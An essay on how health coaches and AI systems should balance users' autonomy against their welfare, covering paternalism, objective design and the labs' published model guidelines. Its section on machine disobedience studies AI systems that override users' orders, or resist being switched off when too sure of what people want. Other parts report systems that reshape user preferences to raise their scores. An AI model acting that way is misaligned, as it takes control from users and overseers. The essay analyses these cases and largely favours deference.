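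Users rated a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which the user had apparently adopted a distorted belief. The share was below average in conversations with signs that users had acted or judged against their own values, and those signs often included regret. Users therefore seem to give lower ratings for this kind of harm mainly when they have noticed it.

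There are other possible explanations. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply. Some users may also have a settled wish to let someone else decide, in which case a thumbs-up is accurate. But a rating doesn't show whether a user is glad to defer or will later regret it.

Developers often train a preference model to predict which replies people will favour, then use its predictions as a reward. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They generated 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, then used the model to select from increasing numbers of them. The share of selected replies that were disempowering hardly changed. Using this model did not strongly encourage disempowering replies, as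 using raw ratings might, but it did not eliminate them either.

### When the system changes its own judge

A coach that sends several messages a day for a year may change what its user wants. Kanwal and Tran build on work by Micah Carroll and colleagues, who treat a person's preferences as something a system's actions can change. A system can then raise its score by giving people more of what they want, or by changing what they want into something easier to provide.

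Suppose Ana would rate two ways of spending her evenings out of ten, now and after a year with an enthusiastic running coach:

| | Ana now | Ana after a year of coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly with friends | 8 | 5 |
| Mostly running | 4 | 9 |

If the coaching app leaves the user as she is, she spends her evenings with friends and rates that life 8. If it turns her into a keen runner, she rates her new life 9, but when she installed the app she would have rated it 4. The 9 and the 4 are both sincere, so measuring her preferences more accurately won't show which should count.

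Carroll and colleagues found that common training methods already favour a person's preferences at one time over those at another. A system that imitates people's past behaviour favours their earlier preferences, while one trained on ratings collected afterwards favours their later ones. They also propose a cautious rule that a system may act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing, judged by every preference the person has or might come to have. This rule forbids the running coach, because Ana currently prefers to spend her evenings with friends. Kanwal and Tran object that doing nothing always satisfies the rule, so a system that follows it may hardly ever help anyone.

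Their own proposal accepts that systems will influence people and sets limits on how. The system should improve its best estimate of the person's well-being, subject to five constraints:

- it should not create too much conflict between the person's immediate wants and longer-term commitments;
- the person should approve of the course taken when looking back on it;
- it should not shift the person's preferences too far or too fast;
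- it should not make the factual beliefs behind those preferences less accurate;
- the less certain it is about what the person wants, the more it should preserve the person's future options.

The limit on shifting preferences is based on the gap between the preferences the person is expected to have with the system and a baseline, such as the preferences they would have had without it. The gap at each time must stay below one threshold, and the sum of the gaps must stay below another. Suppose the weight Ana gives to exercise would have stayed at 0.30, but with the coach it is 0.32 after one month, 0.35 after two and 0.40 after three. The gaps are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10, for a total of 0.17. If the thresholds are 0.12 for any one gap and 0.15 for the total, the coach exceeds the second in the third month.

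This constraint is needed partly because looking back is a weak check. The running coach passes it easily, since the coach has already changed the runner who looks back. But limiting influence can block changes that people ask for. A smoker may install an app to help her stop wanting cigarettes. Without the app, she would go on wanting them, so the better it works, the sooner it reaches its limit. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for addiction, and they let designers choose another. That choice will largely determine which changes count as improvements.

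*Constructive Alignment* proposes a framework and reports no experiment. The framework requires a system to estimate preferences that nobody can observe directly, including those a person would have developed without the system. The constraint on factual beliefs is probably the easiest to apply to a health coach, because a developer can check what the coach tells people about blood pressure against medical evidence.

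### An outside influence or part of the user's will

Kühler thinks that an app can be paternalistic even when the user wants it to change her, as the smoker does, because agreeing to use it does not mean agreeing to everything it does to influence her.

Kühler supports this view of consent by pointing out that someone may invite a friend to influence her everyday decisions and still have cause to complain if he hides a worthwhile option because he thinks it would be bad for her. He also argues that the app itself can be paternalistic, not only the company or insurer behind it. If parents leave an older child in charge of a younger one, the parents may be behaving paternalistically, but so is the older child who decides when to step in. The comparison with the older child fits software that works out its own methods better than software that follows a fixed schedule.

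Kühler adds that an app cannot determine whether its user values health for its own sake or as a means to something else. If Ana wants to be fit so she can hike with friends, an app's advice to skip the hike and rest may defeat the purpose of her fitness. He still thinks some of these apps' influence may be acceptable if developers can justify the definition of health and explain the app's suggestions in terms people understand.

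The opposing view is that an app someone has chosen can be a "volitional aid", a part of her own will outside her head. It draws on a 1998 paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if he relies on it as others rely on memory. Putting an alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom supports willpower in a similar way. If Ana has decided to become more active and picked an app to hold her to it, the evening message carries out her decision. Paternalism normally involves one agent imposing on another, and on this view there is no other agent.

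The argument depends on a distinction between large decisions, such as becoming more active, and small ones, such as whether to walk tonight. A person may gain control over the large decisions by giving up some control over the small ones. This plausibly describes many people who buy fitness trackers. But the argument applies only if the user set the goal and understands how the app will persuade her. It does not cover an app that an insurer has designed to reduce its own costs. A commercial coach may fall between the two, because the user chooses the goal and the company writes the instructions.

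### Strict in January, off in March

Suppose that in January Ana asks her automated coach to send strict reminders every evening and accept no excuses. On a wet day in March, she tells it to turn them off.

On Kühler's account, Ana's request in January was not consent to every later message, and by March she has withdrawn it. A coach that continues for the sake of her health is acting paternalistically. This answer is clear but gives little weight to the possibility that in January Ana foresaw such an evening and wanted help to get through it.

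The volitional-aid view does take account of it, but what the coach should do depends on why she wants the reminders off. If she is just tired and wet, the coach is arguably carrying out her larger decision. If she has concluded that she doesn't want to spend every evening this way, the coach has become an outside influence enforcing a decision she no longer endorses, and both views imply that it should stop.

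Two well-known stories illustrate the difference. Ulysses orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his pleas, because he knows the Sirens' song will take away his judgement until the ship has passed. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it. He asks his wife to hold him to this even if he changes his mind in middle age. The older man is sane but has different ideals, so it is much less obvious that his wife should side with his younger self. Ana in March is closer to the older nobleman than to Ulysses at the mast. She can still think clearly, and she has two months' experience of the reminders, which she lacked when she asked for them.

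A coach could look for evidence of which case it faces. A request typed a minute after a reminder may reflect a passing mood, while one made on a Sunday morning or repeated for a week is more likely to be a decision. The coach could also ask whether she wants silence tonight or for good. It would be better to ask her in January how cancellation should work. If she decided then that any request to cancel would take effect the next morning, the delay would be easier to defend than a waiting period that a company imposed on everyone, because she would have chosen it herself.

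Without such an agreement, the coach should follow the March instruction. If Ana gave it in a bad mood, she can turn the reminders back on the next day, having missed a walk or two. If she meant it, a coach that ignores her will pressure her every evening, and she will have no reason to trust its other settings.

### Who should choose the number

An app that respects Ana's wish to be more active still needs a goal. *Effectiveness of Step Goal Personalization Strategies on Physical Activity* (Liu, Bijmolt and colleagues, 2026) compares goals set by users with goals set by an algorithm. The data come from SamenGezond, a Dutch health app with a default goal of 2,000 steps a day on five days a week. In February 2023, 3,800 users were asked by email whether this goal suited them. Of the 1,399 who replied, 933 kept it, 230 set their own goal and 236 chose to have the algorithm set one.

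The algorithm ranked each person's daily step counts from the previous four weeks and used the one just below the median as the goal, so someone with ten days of data got their fourth-lowest count. It kept these goals between 2,000 and 8,000 steps, and gave people with fewer than seven days of data a standard goal of 1,500 or 3,500. The researchers compared each group over four weeks with similar users who had ignored the email or never received it. People who set their own goal gained 542 steps a day relative to their comparison group, and people who used the algorithm gained 616. The difference was small enough to be due to chance.

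The results varied with how active people had been before. The table shows the gain in steps per week.

| Previous activity | Set their own goal | Algorithm set the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 384 | 5,094 |
| Middle half | 5,842 | 5,278 |
| Highest quarter | 4,266 | 1,446 |

Gains were smallest among the least active people who set their own goals and the most active people whose goals the algorithm set. Liu and colleagues suggest that these goals were too high. The least active people chose 3,730 steps a day on average, while the algorithm gave similar people 2,844. Among the most active, people chose 5,700 and the algorithm chose 7,061.

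Building an app around this table would be a mistake. The groups are small, and among the most active people the gap between the two methods is 2,820 steps, less than its standard error of roughly 3,400. The gap among the least active is better supported, at about 1.9 standard errors. People also chose which group to join. Even those who kept the default goal gained 251 steps a day, so part of every gain may come from the email itself or from the sort of person who answers it. Subtracting 251 leaves daily gains of about 290 steps for people who set their own goal and 365 for those who used the algorithm.

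Two thirds of those who replied were content with an undemanding goal, and about half of those who wanted a new one preferred not to choose the number. An app that made everyone set their own goal to respect their autonomy would therefore go against the wishes of many users. The study measured steps, so it does not show which group was happier with its goal a month later.

### When a machine should disobey

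Smitha Milli, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined the case for disobedience in *Should Robots Be Obedient?* (2017). In their model, a person gives a machine a series of orders that usually, but not always, serve the person's own preferences. An obedient machine carries out each order, while the alternative infers the person's preferences from all the orders so far and does whatever would serve them best. They proved that the machine that infers preferences can do better than the obedient one if the person makes mistakes.

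An app that sometimes overrides a user's orders can do what she wants more often than one that always obeys, because one mistaken order carries little weight among many. Suppose Ana wants a reminder every evening but presses the wrong button 30% of the time. An obedient app does what she wants on 70% of evenings, while one that follows the majority of her last five orders does so on about 84%.

The advantage disappears if the app's model of Ana is wrong. Suppose instead that she never presses the wrong button, and wants silence on the one evening in five when she has a guest. An app with no information about guests gets four requests for a reminder for every request for silence, and treats the request for silence as a slip. It is right on 80% of evenings, while an obedient app is right on all of them. It also errs on the evenings when a reminder is least welcome. Milli and colleagues found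 that performance suffered when a machine was wrong about what mattered to the person or how often the person made mistakes. They concluded that a machine might sometimes disobey, but should err on the side of obedience.

The same danger appears in the off-switch game, in which a machine can act at once, do nothing, or let a person decide whether to switch it off. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, restate the original result that a machine has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what the person wants and considers the person irrational. They prove that when people reason imperfectly, a machine will remain under human supervision only if it represents its own uncertainty about what people want. A health app that stores a single best guess about what Ana wants does not meet this condition.

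Benavoli and colleagues also show how a badly designed question can make people look irrational. Ana may have no settled view on whether a close friendship matters more than a healthy heart. If a questionnaire forces her to choose, she may pick one today and the other next week. The app will count this inconsistency as error, which gives it less reason to defer to her. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people leave options unranked.

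### Working out when an override pays

Suppose Ana refuses a recommendation and the software must decide whether to override her refusal. If she is mistaken, overriding her brings a benefit of 10. If she isn't, it costs her 15. Let p be the probability that she is mistaken when the software overrides her. The expected gain is

10p − 15(1 − p) = 25p − 15

At p = 0.80 the gain is 5, and at p = 0.55 it is −1.25. The break-even point is p = 15/25 = 0.60, so the software must be right at least 60% of the time to avoid making Ana worse off on average. If its model is wrong, it may estimate p at 0.80 when the true figure is 0.55, and its overrides will then do harm on average while appearing to help.

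A detector's reported accuracy can be much higher than p, as in the example of ChatGPT users at risk. Suppose Ana refuses 100 recommendations and is mistaken in 20 of those refusals. A detector that classifies 80% of both kinds correctly will flag 16 of the 20 mistaken refusals, but also 16 of the 80 sound ones. Only 16 of the 32 refusals it flags are mistaken, so p is 0.50 and each override loses 2.5 on average.

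In general, the break-even point is the harm from a wrong override divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of a right one. If the benefit is 1,000 and the harm is still 15, overriding is worthwhile when p is above about 1.5%. This is why an insulin pump can reasonably wake its wearer to warn of dangerously low blood sugar, even though the reading may be a sensor error. The benefit of an evening walk is much smaller. Some people also mind losing control even when the system is right. If that adds a loss of 3 for Ana each time, the expected gain falls to 25p − 18 and the break-even point rises to 72%.

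The software may be able to ask before it acts. Suppose a question always reveals whether Ana is mistaken, but the annoyance makes her worse off by 1. Asking is then worth 10p − 1, which is 7 at p = 0.80 and 4.5 at p = 0.55. Overriding without asking is better only if p is above about 0.93. Real questions are less reliable, and the annoyance grows if the software asks every night. Still, software that can ask should do so unless there is a strong reason not to, such as an emergency or an unconscious user.

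### The car that would not start

Kühler imagines a car that won't start if its driver is drunk or too tired. Many cars sold in the United States for the 1974 model year wouldn't start until everyone in the front seats had fastened their seat belts. Federal safety rules required this device, called an interlock, in new cars that lacked automatic protection such as airbags. Sensors in the front seats detected whether anyone was sitting there. The driver had to sit down before buckling, so the car wouldn't start if the belt had simply been left fastened.

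A heavy bag of groceries or a dog on the passenger seat could also stop the car from starting, because the sensor registered it as a passenger. The interlock also applied to someone moving a car a few metres up a drive, who had almost nothing to gain from a belt. It overrode drivers who knew the risks and still didn't want to wear one, which was hard paternalism insofar as it was meant to protect the drivers themselves. The interlock could not distinguish any of these cases from a driver who had forgotten to buckle up.

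Roadside surveys found that people wore belts more often in cars with the interlock than in earlier models, so it improved the metric. But many owners disconnected it or paid a mechanic to do so, and many complained to Congress. In October 1974, little more than a year after the first of these cars went on sale, Congress prohibited the regulator from requiring interlocks. In response to the same backlash, the law also restricted a milder reminder by prohibiting the regulator from requiring a warning buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

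## Choosing the objective

The interlock enforced one goal, a fastened belt, regardless of what the driver wanted. A designer could give a system the broader goal of the user's welfare, but would then have to decide what welfare consists of and how much health counts towards it. Most designers make these decisions indirectly, by choosing a weight, a limit or a default setting.

### What a welfare-maximising system could pursue

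If hedonists are right, the system should pursue pleasant experience. Their best argument is that nothing seems good for a person if it never affects how their life feels. A treatment that improves a patient's blood tests but leaves her miserable has not obviously helped her. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse, because they want to have friends and not just feel as though they did. A similar objection applies in health. Even invented sleep scores can change how people feel, so a system that pursued pleasant experience could report excellent sleep every morning, and most users would feel cheated if they found out.

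A desire theorist would have the system give people what they want. This allows for differences between people and avoids telling someone that her life is going well when it contains nothing she cares about. But people can want too little. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) cites Amartya Sen's point that people who have had few opportunities may reconcile themselves to deprivation. A man who has had back pain for 20 years may ask only for stronger painkillers because he has stopped imagining walking without pain. Giving him more information may not help if he has lost the hope that would make him care about it.

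An objective list that includes health and mobility explains what is wrong in his case, and a system using it would suggest physiotherapy. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about such lists than about most moral questions, since nearly everyone accepts that health, security and relationships are part of a good life. The main objection is that a life can count as good under such a list even if the person living it cares about nothing on it. A list can also mislead outsiders. In 1999 Gary Albrecht and Patrick Devlieger reported that 54% of the people with serious disabilities they interviewed rated their quality of life as good or excellent. An observer working from a list might attribute this to lowered expectations, even though many of these people had found other things worth having.

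On all three views, Ana's dinner can be better for her than her walk, because she enjoys the dinner, wants it, and spends it with a friend. A system that counts only her steps would therefore do a poor job of maximising her welfare on any of these views. A designer who wanted to do better would still need a proxy, such as mood ratings for pleasure, choices for desires, or a checklist for objective goods.

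### Gabriel's six targets

Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, asks what an AI system should align with and considers six answers. The table applies each answer to a hypothetical evening when Ana has a fever but had earlier told her coach to remind her to walk every evening.

| Target | What the coach does |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Sends the reminder, because she said every evening |
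| Expressed intentions | Stays silent, because she meant evenings when she is well |
| Revealed preferences | Stays silent if she has usually skipped walks when ill |
| Informed preferences | Does what she would want if she were rational and knew the risks of exercising with a fever |
| Interests or well-being | Tries to keep her at home, even if she wants to go out |
| Values | Follows principles that she or her society accepts, such as warning her and leaving the decision to her |

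A system that follows instructions literally can produce results the user didn't want. Gabriel illustrates this with King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. A system that follows the user's intentions avoids this problem, but people can intend something foolish or harmful, and the system may have to act when nobody has formed an intention.

Revealed preferences give the system plenty of data, but the data fit too many explanations. If Ana skips her walk on nine wet evenings out of ten, she may dislike rain, fear slipping or have a regular visitor on those evenings. Gabriel notes that many different reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, so a system has to assume something about how rational people are before it can choose among those functions. Everyday choices also reveal little about what people want in emergencies, which they rarely face. And some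 people choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or giving too little weight to the future.

Informed preferences correct for ignorance and bad reasoning, but they don't rule out self-harm, because a person can be fully informed, reason well and still want something that is bad for her. Some philosophers reply that it is irrational to devote a life to a worthless goal, such as counting blades of grass. Gabriel answers that they cannot agree on which goals are worthless, and suggests that a person's interests are a less disputed target. A system that served those interests would not help its user to harm herself. But knowing what is good for someone doesn't settle what anyone may do to her, or how to treat other people whom the action affects, such as the guest whom Ana's evening message also interrupts. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also raises the question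 of whether a system should consider only its user.

Gabriel prefers values, by which he means moral principles, because a principle can determine how much the other targets count. John Stuart Mill's harm principle, for instance, leaves people free to act as they wish unless they harm someone else. Gabriel thinks designers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, rather than try to identify the true morality.

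*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that his definition of values is too vague to put into practice. It proposes to treat values as the criteria people use in choosing, excluding those that only serve a further end. A designer could then ask Ana what she paid attention to when she last cut a walk short, which is easier to answer than a question about her principles. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) still uses preferences, but only as evidence of, and a proxy for, the values, norms and reasons from which people construct them. Optimising the preferences themselves therefore risks the same failures as optimising any other proxy.

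### Four rules for combining health and liking

A principle has to become a calculation before software can apply it. Suppose Ana's coach is choosing among four exercise plans. Each has a score from 0 to 100 for its effect on her health, H, and another for how much she would like it, L. The designer could use any of these rules:

- health alone: choose the highest H;
- liking alone: choose the highest L;
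- a weighted sum: choose the highest wH + (1 − w)L, where w is the weight on health, from 0 to 1;
- a health floor: choose the highest L among plans with H of at least f.

| Plan | Health | Liking | Score with equal weights | Meets a floor of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 55.0 | yes |
| B | 75 | 60 | 67.5 | yes |
| C | 55 | 75 | 65.0 | yes |
| D | 35 | 95 | 65.0 | no |

Given the same facts about Ana, the system selects A if it optimises only health, D if it optimises only liking, B if it weights the two equally, and C if it applies a floor of 50.

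Health alone selects the plan she likes least, and she may not stick to it. If her chance of keeping to a plan is L/100, and her health score is 30 if she gives up, the expected scores are:

A: 0.20 × 90 + 0.80 × 30 = 42

B: 0.60 × 75 + 0.40 × 30 = 57

C comes to about 49 and D to about 35, so even a designer who cares only about health should offer B. As with the strict insulin pump, this protects Ana only if she can quit.

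Scoring plans only by how much Ana likes them fails when her liking rests on a mistake. She may prefer D because she wrongly thinks gentle strolls will lower her blood pressure enough to avoid medication. How the coach asks can also matter. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* distinguishes judging something good of its kind from preferring it all things considered. Ana could sincerely call A the best exercise plan of the four and still not want it, so asking her which plan is best would produce the wrong scores for L.

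The weight on health, w, sets how much liking makes up for a loss of health. At w = 0.5, one point of liking makes up for one point of health. At w = 0.7, it takes 2.3 points. D wins if w is below about 0.47, B wins between 0.47 and 0.73, and A wins above that. C is a reasonable compromise, but it never wins, because it beats D only if w is above 0.5 and beats B only if w is below 0.43. A designer who adjusted the weight until the results looked right would never see C recommended, and might wrongly conclude that no user wanted it.

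A weighted sum also depends on how people use the scale. Suppose Ana has the same preferences but avoids extreme answers, and scores her liking for the four plans as 42.5, 52.5, 56.25 and 61.25. With equal weights, A now scores 66.25 and B 63.75. She gets the plan she likes least because she answered cautiously. Oralytics uses a weighted rule of this kind to penalise prompting, and its designers had to express annoyance in seconds of brushing.

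A floor on the health score guarantees a minimum but gives no weight to health above it. If the coach found a fifth plan with a health score of 95 and a liking score of 74, it would still choose C under the floor of 50, giving up 40 points of health for one point of liking. A small change in a score near the floor can also change the plan. If a new study lowered C's health score from 55 to 49, the coach would move Ana to B, although C would be only slightly worse for her than before. The floor can instead apply to the liking score, to protect her wishes. A rule that chose the healthiest plan with a liking score of at least 50 would give her B.

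The weight should come from Ana, because it represents how much of one part of her life she would give up for another. A floor on the health score needs a different justification, since it can overrule her. A clinician can say what score makes a plan dangerous, but not whether she may accept the danger. If she cannot lower the floor, whoever set it has to compare the harm it prevents with the harm of being wrong about her, as with any other override.

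### Recipes that people will eat

Recipe recommenders have used both weights and limits to account for health. In 2015 Mouzhi Ge, Francesco Ricci and David Massimo described one that combined a recipe's predicted rating with how well its calories suited the user. The choice of weights can change which recipe such a system recommends. In a made-up example, lentil soup has a health score of 80 and a predicted liking of 70, while lasagne has 45 and 92. With equal weights, the soup scores 75 and the lasagne 68.5, but if the weight on health drops to 0.3, the lasagne scores 77.9 and the soup 73.

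The result also depends on how accurately the system predicts the user's tastes. With equal weights, the system wrongly chooses the soup if its predicted liking is more than 13 points too high, which is about two thirds of a star on a five-star scale. Errors of that size are common. The algorithm that won the Netflix Prize for predicting film ratings had a typical error of about 0.86 stars. A user who keeps getting soup she dislikes may blame the weight on health when the system has mispredicted her tastes.

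Yum-me, which Longqi Yang and colleagues described in 2017, treats health more like a minimum requirement. It first selects recipes that suit the user's nutritional goals and dietary restrictions, then ranks them by taste. It learns the user's tastes by asking them to choose between pictures of food. In a study with 60 people, participants accepted 72.5% of its suggestions, compared with 50.8% from a recommender that used a conventional questionnaire. Yum-me achieved this without dropping its nutritional limits, so some apparent conflicts between health and taste come from knowing too little about what people like. The study did not record whether participants cooked the meals or became healthier.

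### Stating what must not happen

Setting a weight by trial and error is risky if a bad choice can hurt someone. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed a method in which a person instead states an outcome to avoid and how large a chance of breaking that limit they will tolerate. The algorithm must satisfy

Pr(g ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

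where g measures how far the policy it returns exceeds the limit on the bad outcome, and δ is the tolerated chance that it does. With δ = 0.05, the algorithm may return a policy that breaks the limit at most 5% of the time. Within this constraint, it tries to maximise its reward as usual.

The person who writes the constraint only has to recognise bad outcomes, for example by marking each day as acceptable or not. The algorithm uses past data to work out which policies would lead to more bad days, so the person doesn't need to know which policies are dangerous.

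Thomas and colleagues tested the method on a standard rule for insulin before a meal:

dose = (glucose − target) ÷ CF + carbohydrate ÷ CR

A doctor adjusts CF and CR for each patient. For someone with a glucose level of 180, a target of 120 and a meal containing 60 grams of carbohydrate, a CF of 12.5 and a CR of 10 give a dose of 4.8 + 6 = 10.8 units of insulin. Lowering the CR to 8.5 raises the dose to about 11.9 units. For the simulated patient in the study, a CR near 8.5 caused frequent low glucose, and the best value was close to 10.

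The imaginary doctor began with a range of 8.5 to 11 for CR and 10 to 15 for CF, and the simulated patient used a random pair from this range each day. The algorithm then considered 27 narrower ranges. For each one, it reweighted the records to estimate how much low glucose the patient would have, as the sepsis system's developers did to estimate deaths. It kept only the ranges it could show, with enough confidence, were no worse than the doctor's. From these, it chose the one with the best expected reward, which penalised both high and low glucose. If no range passed, it reported no solution and kept the doctor's range.

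The researchers compared this with an algorithm that maximised the same reward without the constraint. The reward penalised low glucose twice as heavily as equally large upward deviations, but the unconstrained algorithm still often chose a range that increased low glucose, especially when it had little data. The chance of this fell below 5% only after about 75 days of records. The constrained algorithm did not increase low glucose in any of 200 trials. For this patient, it acted some weeks later, often leaving the treatment alone until it had 100 to 150 days of data, but with six months of data it nearly always found an improvement.

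The evidence comes from one simulated adult. The zero failures also depended partly on an approximate model of the patient, which made the estimates less noisy. Without that model, the algorithm sometimes caused more low glucose, though in well under 5% of trials. The statistical test is also approximate, so Thomas and colleagues call the algorithm "quasi-Seldonian". The method cannot prevent a harm that nobody specified.

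The paper's "user", who states the constraint, is the person building the system and not necessarily the patient. In the insulin test, the researchers chose to limit low glucose. A patient more worried about alarms at night could ask for a constraint on those, because the method works for any outcome that someone can record. A different constraint would protect a different interest, as with the swapped objectives in the earlier insulin studies.

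Strict limits require a lot of evidence. Suppose Ana will accept a new schedule of reminders only if she can be 95% confident that it spoils fewer than one evening in ten. If it spoils none, she needs 29 evenings of evidence, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. For a limit of one evening in a hundred, she would need 299. An algorithm that never found enough evidence would keep her on the old schedule, even if that schedule was unacceptable.

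### What the laboratories have written down

Episodes of low glucose are easy to count, but the ways a chatbot can harm someone are hard to list in advance. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore written their general objectives mostly in prose.

In *Claude's Constitution* (21 January 2026), Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues set out Anthropic's intentions for its models. They ask the model to respect "the user's right to make decisions about things within their own life and purview", and to give weight to the user's "long-term flourishing" but "without being paternalistic or dishonest". They generally favour autonomy over welfare when someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only that person. Users can ask the model to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, provided there are no signs of risk.

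OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revises regularly. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, describes a balance between users' autonomy and precautions against harm. In October 2025 the company added guidance against language that could encourage isolation or emotional reliance on the model. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI says that one purpose of the document is for models to "respect user freedom, and behave safely". The company also says it wants models to serve the user's benefit, not its own revenue or the time people spend on the site.

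Neither laboratory gives a number for how much wellbeing should count. If an adult asked for help following plan D, a model that behaved as either laboratory intends would probably explain why B is healthier and then help with D. This is close to counting liking alone, with a duty to inform and limits for serious danger. Both laboratories let companies that build on their models adjust the models' behaviour, so a fitness company could make its coach give more weight to health. Askell and colleagues ask the model to respect a company's reasonable product decisions as well as the user's choices, so the model has some reason to follow both a company's instruction to encourage more steps and a user's request to stop mentioning them.

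Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement than on fixed rules. One reason, Askell and colleagues suggest, is that training a model always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this doesn't serve the person, could teach it to care more about protecting itself than about the user. A floor in an insulin algorithm has no such side effects, because the algorithm does not generalise from it to other situations. But judgement is harder to check, because reviewers may disagree about whether a reply was paternalistic, whereas an engineer can count how often a pump breaks a limit. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that the model's behaviour may not always match the document.

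### Training for wellbeing

Some researchers want wellbeing to be part of the training objective, not just the instructions. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer at least one mode that they train and evaluate for users' long-term wellbeing instead of approval of the next reply. They give the example of someone who repeatedly asks for reassurance about a possible romantic partner. Each comforting reply may be reasonable, but over several weeks the replies can keep the person from facing the truth, an effect that a reward based on single replies does not measure.

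In a British study of 2,302 people, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues found that about three quarters of those who discussed their health, career or relationships with a chatbot later reported following its advice. Two to three weeks afterwards, their wellbeing was no higher than that of people who had chatted about hobbies. The study compared the effects of one short conversation, so it doesn't show what a year of coaching would do.

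Anderson and colleagues propose asking volunteers about regret, clarity and progress days or weeks after a conversation. They describe three ways to turn the answers into training signals, each needing more resources than the last. The first is to score each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as separating emotional support from agreement. The second is to train a model to predict how a conversation will turn out from its opening part. The third is to compare whole conversations by their later results. All three depend on a measure of wellbeing that someone has chosen, so they share its faults. People who regret following the advice may also be less likely to answer the follow-up questions.

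*Positive Alignment*, whose authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argues more broadly that safety research steers systems away from harm without steering them towards anything good. A system could pass every safety test and still flatter and distract its users. The paper proposes flourishing as a further target, covering health, meaning, character and relationships, and says individuals and communities should define flourishing for themselves.

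Both papers address the charge of paternalism. People disagree about what wellbeing is, so a company that trains a system to promote it may impose its own version on millions of people while calling this help. *Positive Alignment* accepts that a system with hidden values could do this. In response, it distinguishes guidance that a user has authorised from goals that experts set for her. Users could choose a system that simply follows instructions or one that holds them to their long-term aims.

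Anderson and colleagues propose a more practical version of the same answer, in which users would choose among a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them and a coach that challenges them. The coach would give a short reason whenever it disagreed, based on the user's own goals or the evidence. The user could overrule it, change the goal or leave the mode at any time, and the company would disclose what it had optimised each mode for. They concede that this does not remove all paternalism, because labels and default settings still steer people.

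### Whether opting in is enough

Opting in best answers the charge for someone like Ana in January, who understands the coach, asks for strictness and can stop it in March. But Kühler's objection about consent still applies to the coach's methods. The stated reasons that Anderson and colleagues propose would help with the methods she can see, but would not reveal that the coach had learned to raise some topics when she was tired and easier to persuade.

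The option to leave also protects a user less than it seems to if the coach has changed what she wants, as the hypothetical running coach did. Changing a setting back does not always undo its results, such as a friendship that lapsed while she was training.

Few people may opt in at all. In a trial in the Philippines, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers a savings account that they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% signed up. Smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than those who did not. If the whole effect came from the people who signed up, it raised their chance of passing by

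3 ÷ 0.11 ≈ 27 percentage points

The offer therefore seems to have worked well for the few who wanted it and done nothing for the other 89%. A wellbeing mode could follow the same pattern. In experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues, people trusted flattering chatbots more and were more willing to use them again, so the people whom flattery harms may be the least inclined to choose a franker one.

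Turning the mode on for everyone would reach more people. Suppose that, of 100 users, 60 would gain 5 points of welfare from a frank coach and 40 would lose 3 points through annoyance. If the mode is off by default and 11 of the 60 turn it on, the total gain is 55. If it is on by default, half of the 40 turn it off after losing 1 point each, and the other half never find the switch, the total is

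60 × 5 − 20 × 1 − 20 × 3 = 220

This is four times as much, but it leaves 20 people with a coach they do not want. Some of Google's subscribers have been in this position, because they wanted to hide its coach and could not find the option. A designer who counts only total welfare will turn the mode on, but one who thinks people should not have to search for a way to refuse will leave it off and accept that most of those it could help will never use it.

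Asking everyone to choose at the start is a compromise. Gabriel Carroll and colleagues found that when an American company required new employees to decide whether to join a retirement plan, with no default, enrolment was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to opt in. But people have to answer before they have used the coach, so the app should ask again after a month. It shouldn't ask too often, since most users of the Dutch step-counting app ignored even a single email about their goal.

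The default mode also has an objective, which applies to everyone who never chooses a mode. If that objective is approval or time on the site, the default can still harm them, even if the company also offers a better mode. Opting in can justify a strict coach for users who ask for one, but the company still shouldn't neglect everyone else.

### Who has to decide

Users are in the best position to decide how much health they would trade for money, pleasure or time, and when to stop. They can delegate the details, as many users of the Dutch app did when they let an algorithm set their step goal. Asking them to choose a weight from 0 to 1 does not really give them the decision, because few people know what a weight of 0.6 implies. If Ana were instead shown plans B and D and asked which she prefers, her answer would show whether her weight is above or below 0.47.

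Clinicians should judge how each plan is likely to affect a patient's health and whether she is well enough to choose. They may also need to agree on a safe range of settings with her, as they do with wearers of the 780G pump. How to weigh health against comfort depends on the patient's values, so clinicians should ask her before deciding it.

Companies choose the reward, the default and how easily people can leave. They also decide what to tell users about the objective, and they have the data to check whether people regret following the system's advice. Since they can profit from engagement alone, their assurance is weak evidence that they have chosen well. Publishing the objective would at least let outsiders compare it with how the product behaves.

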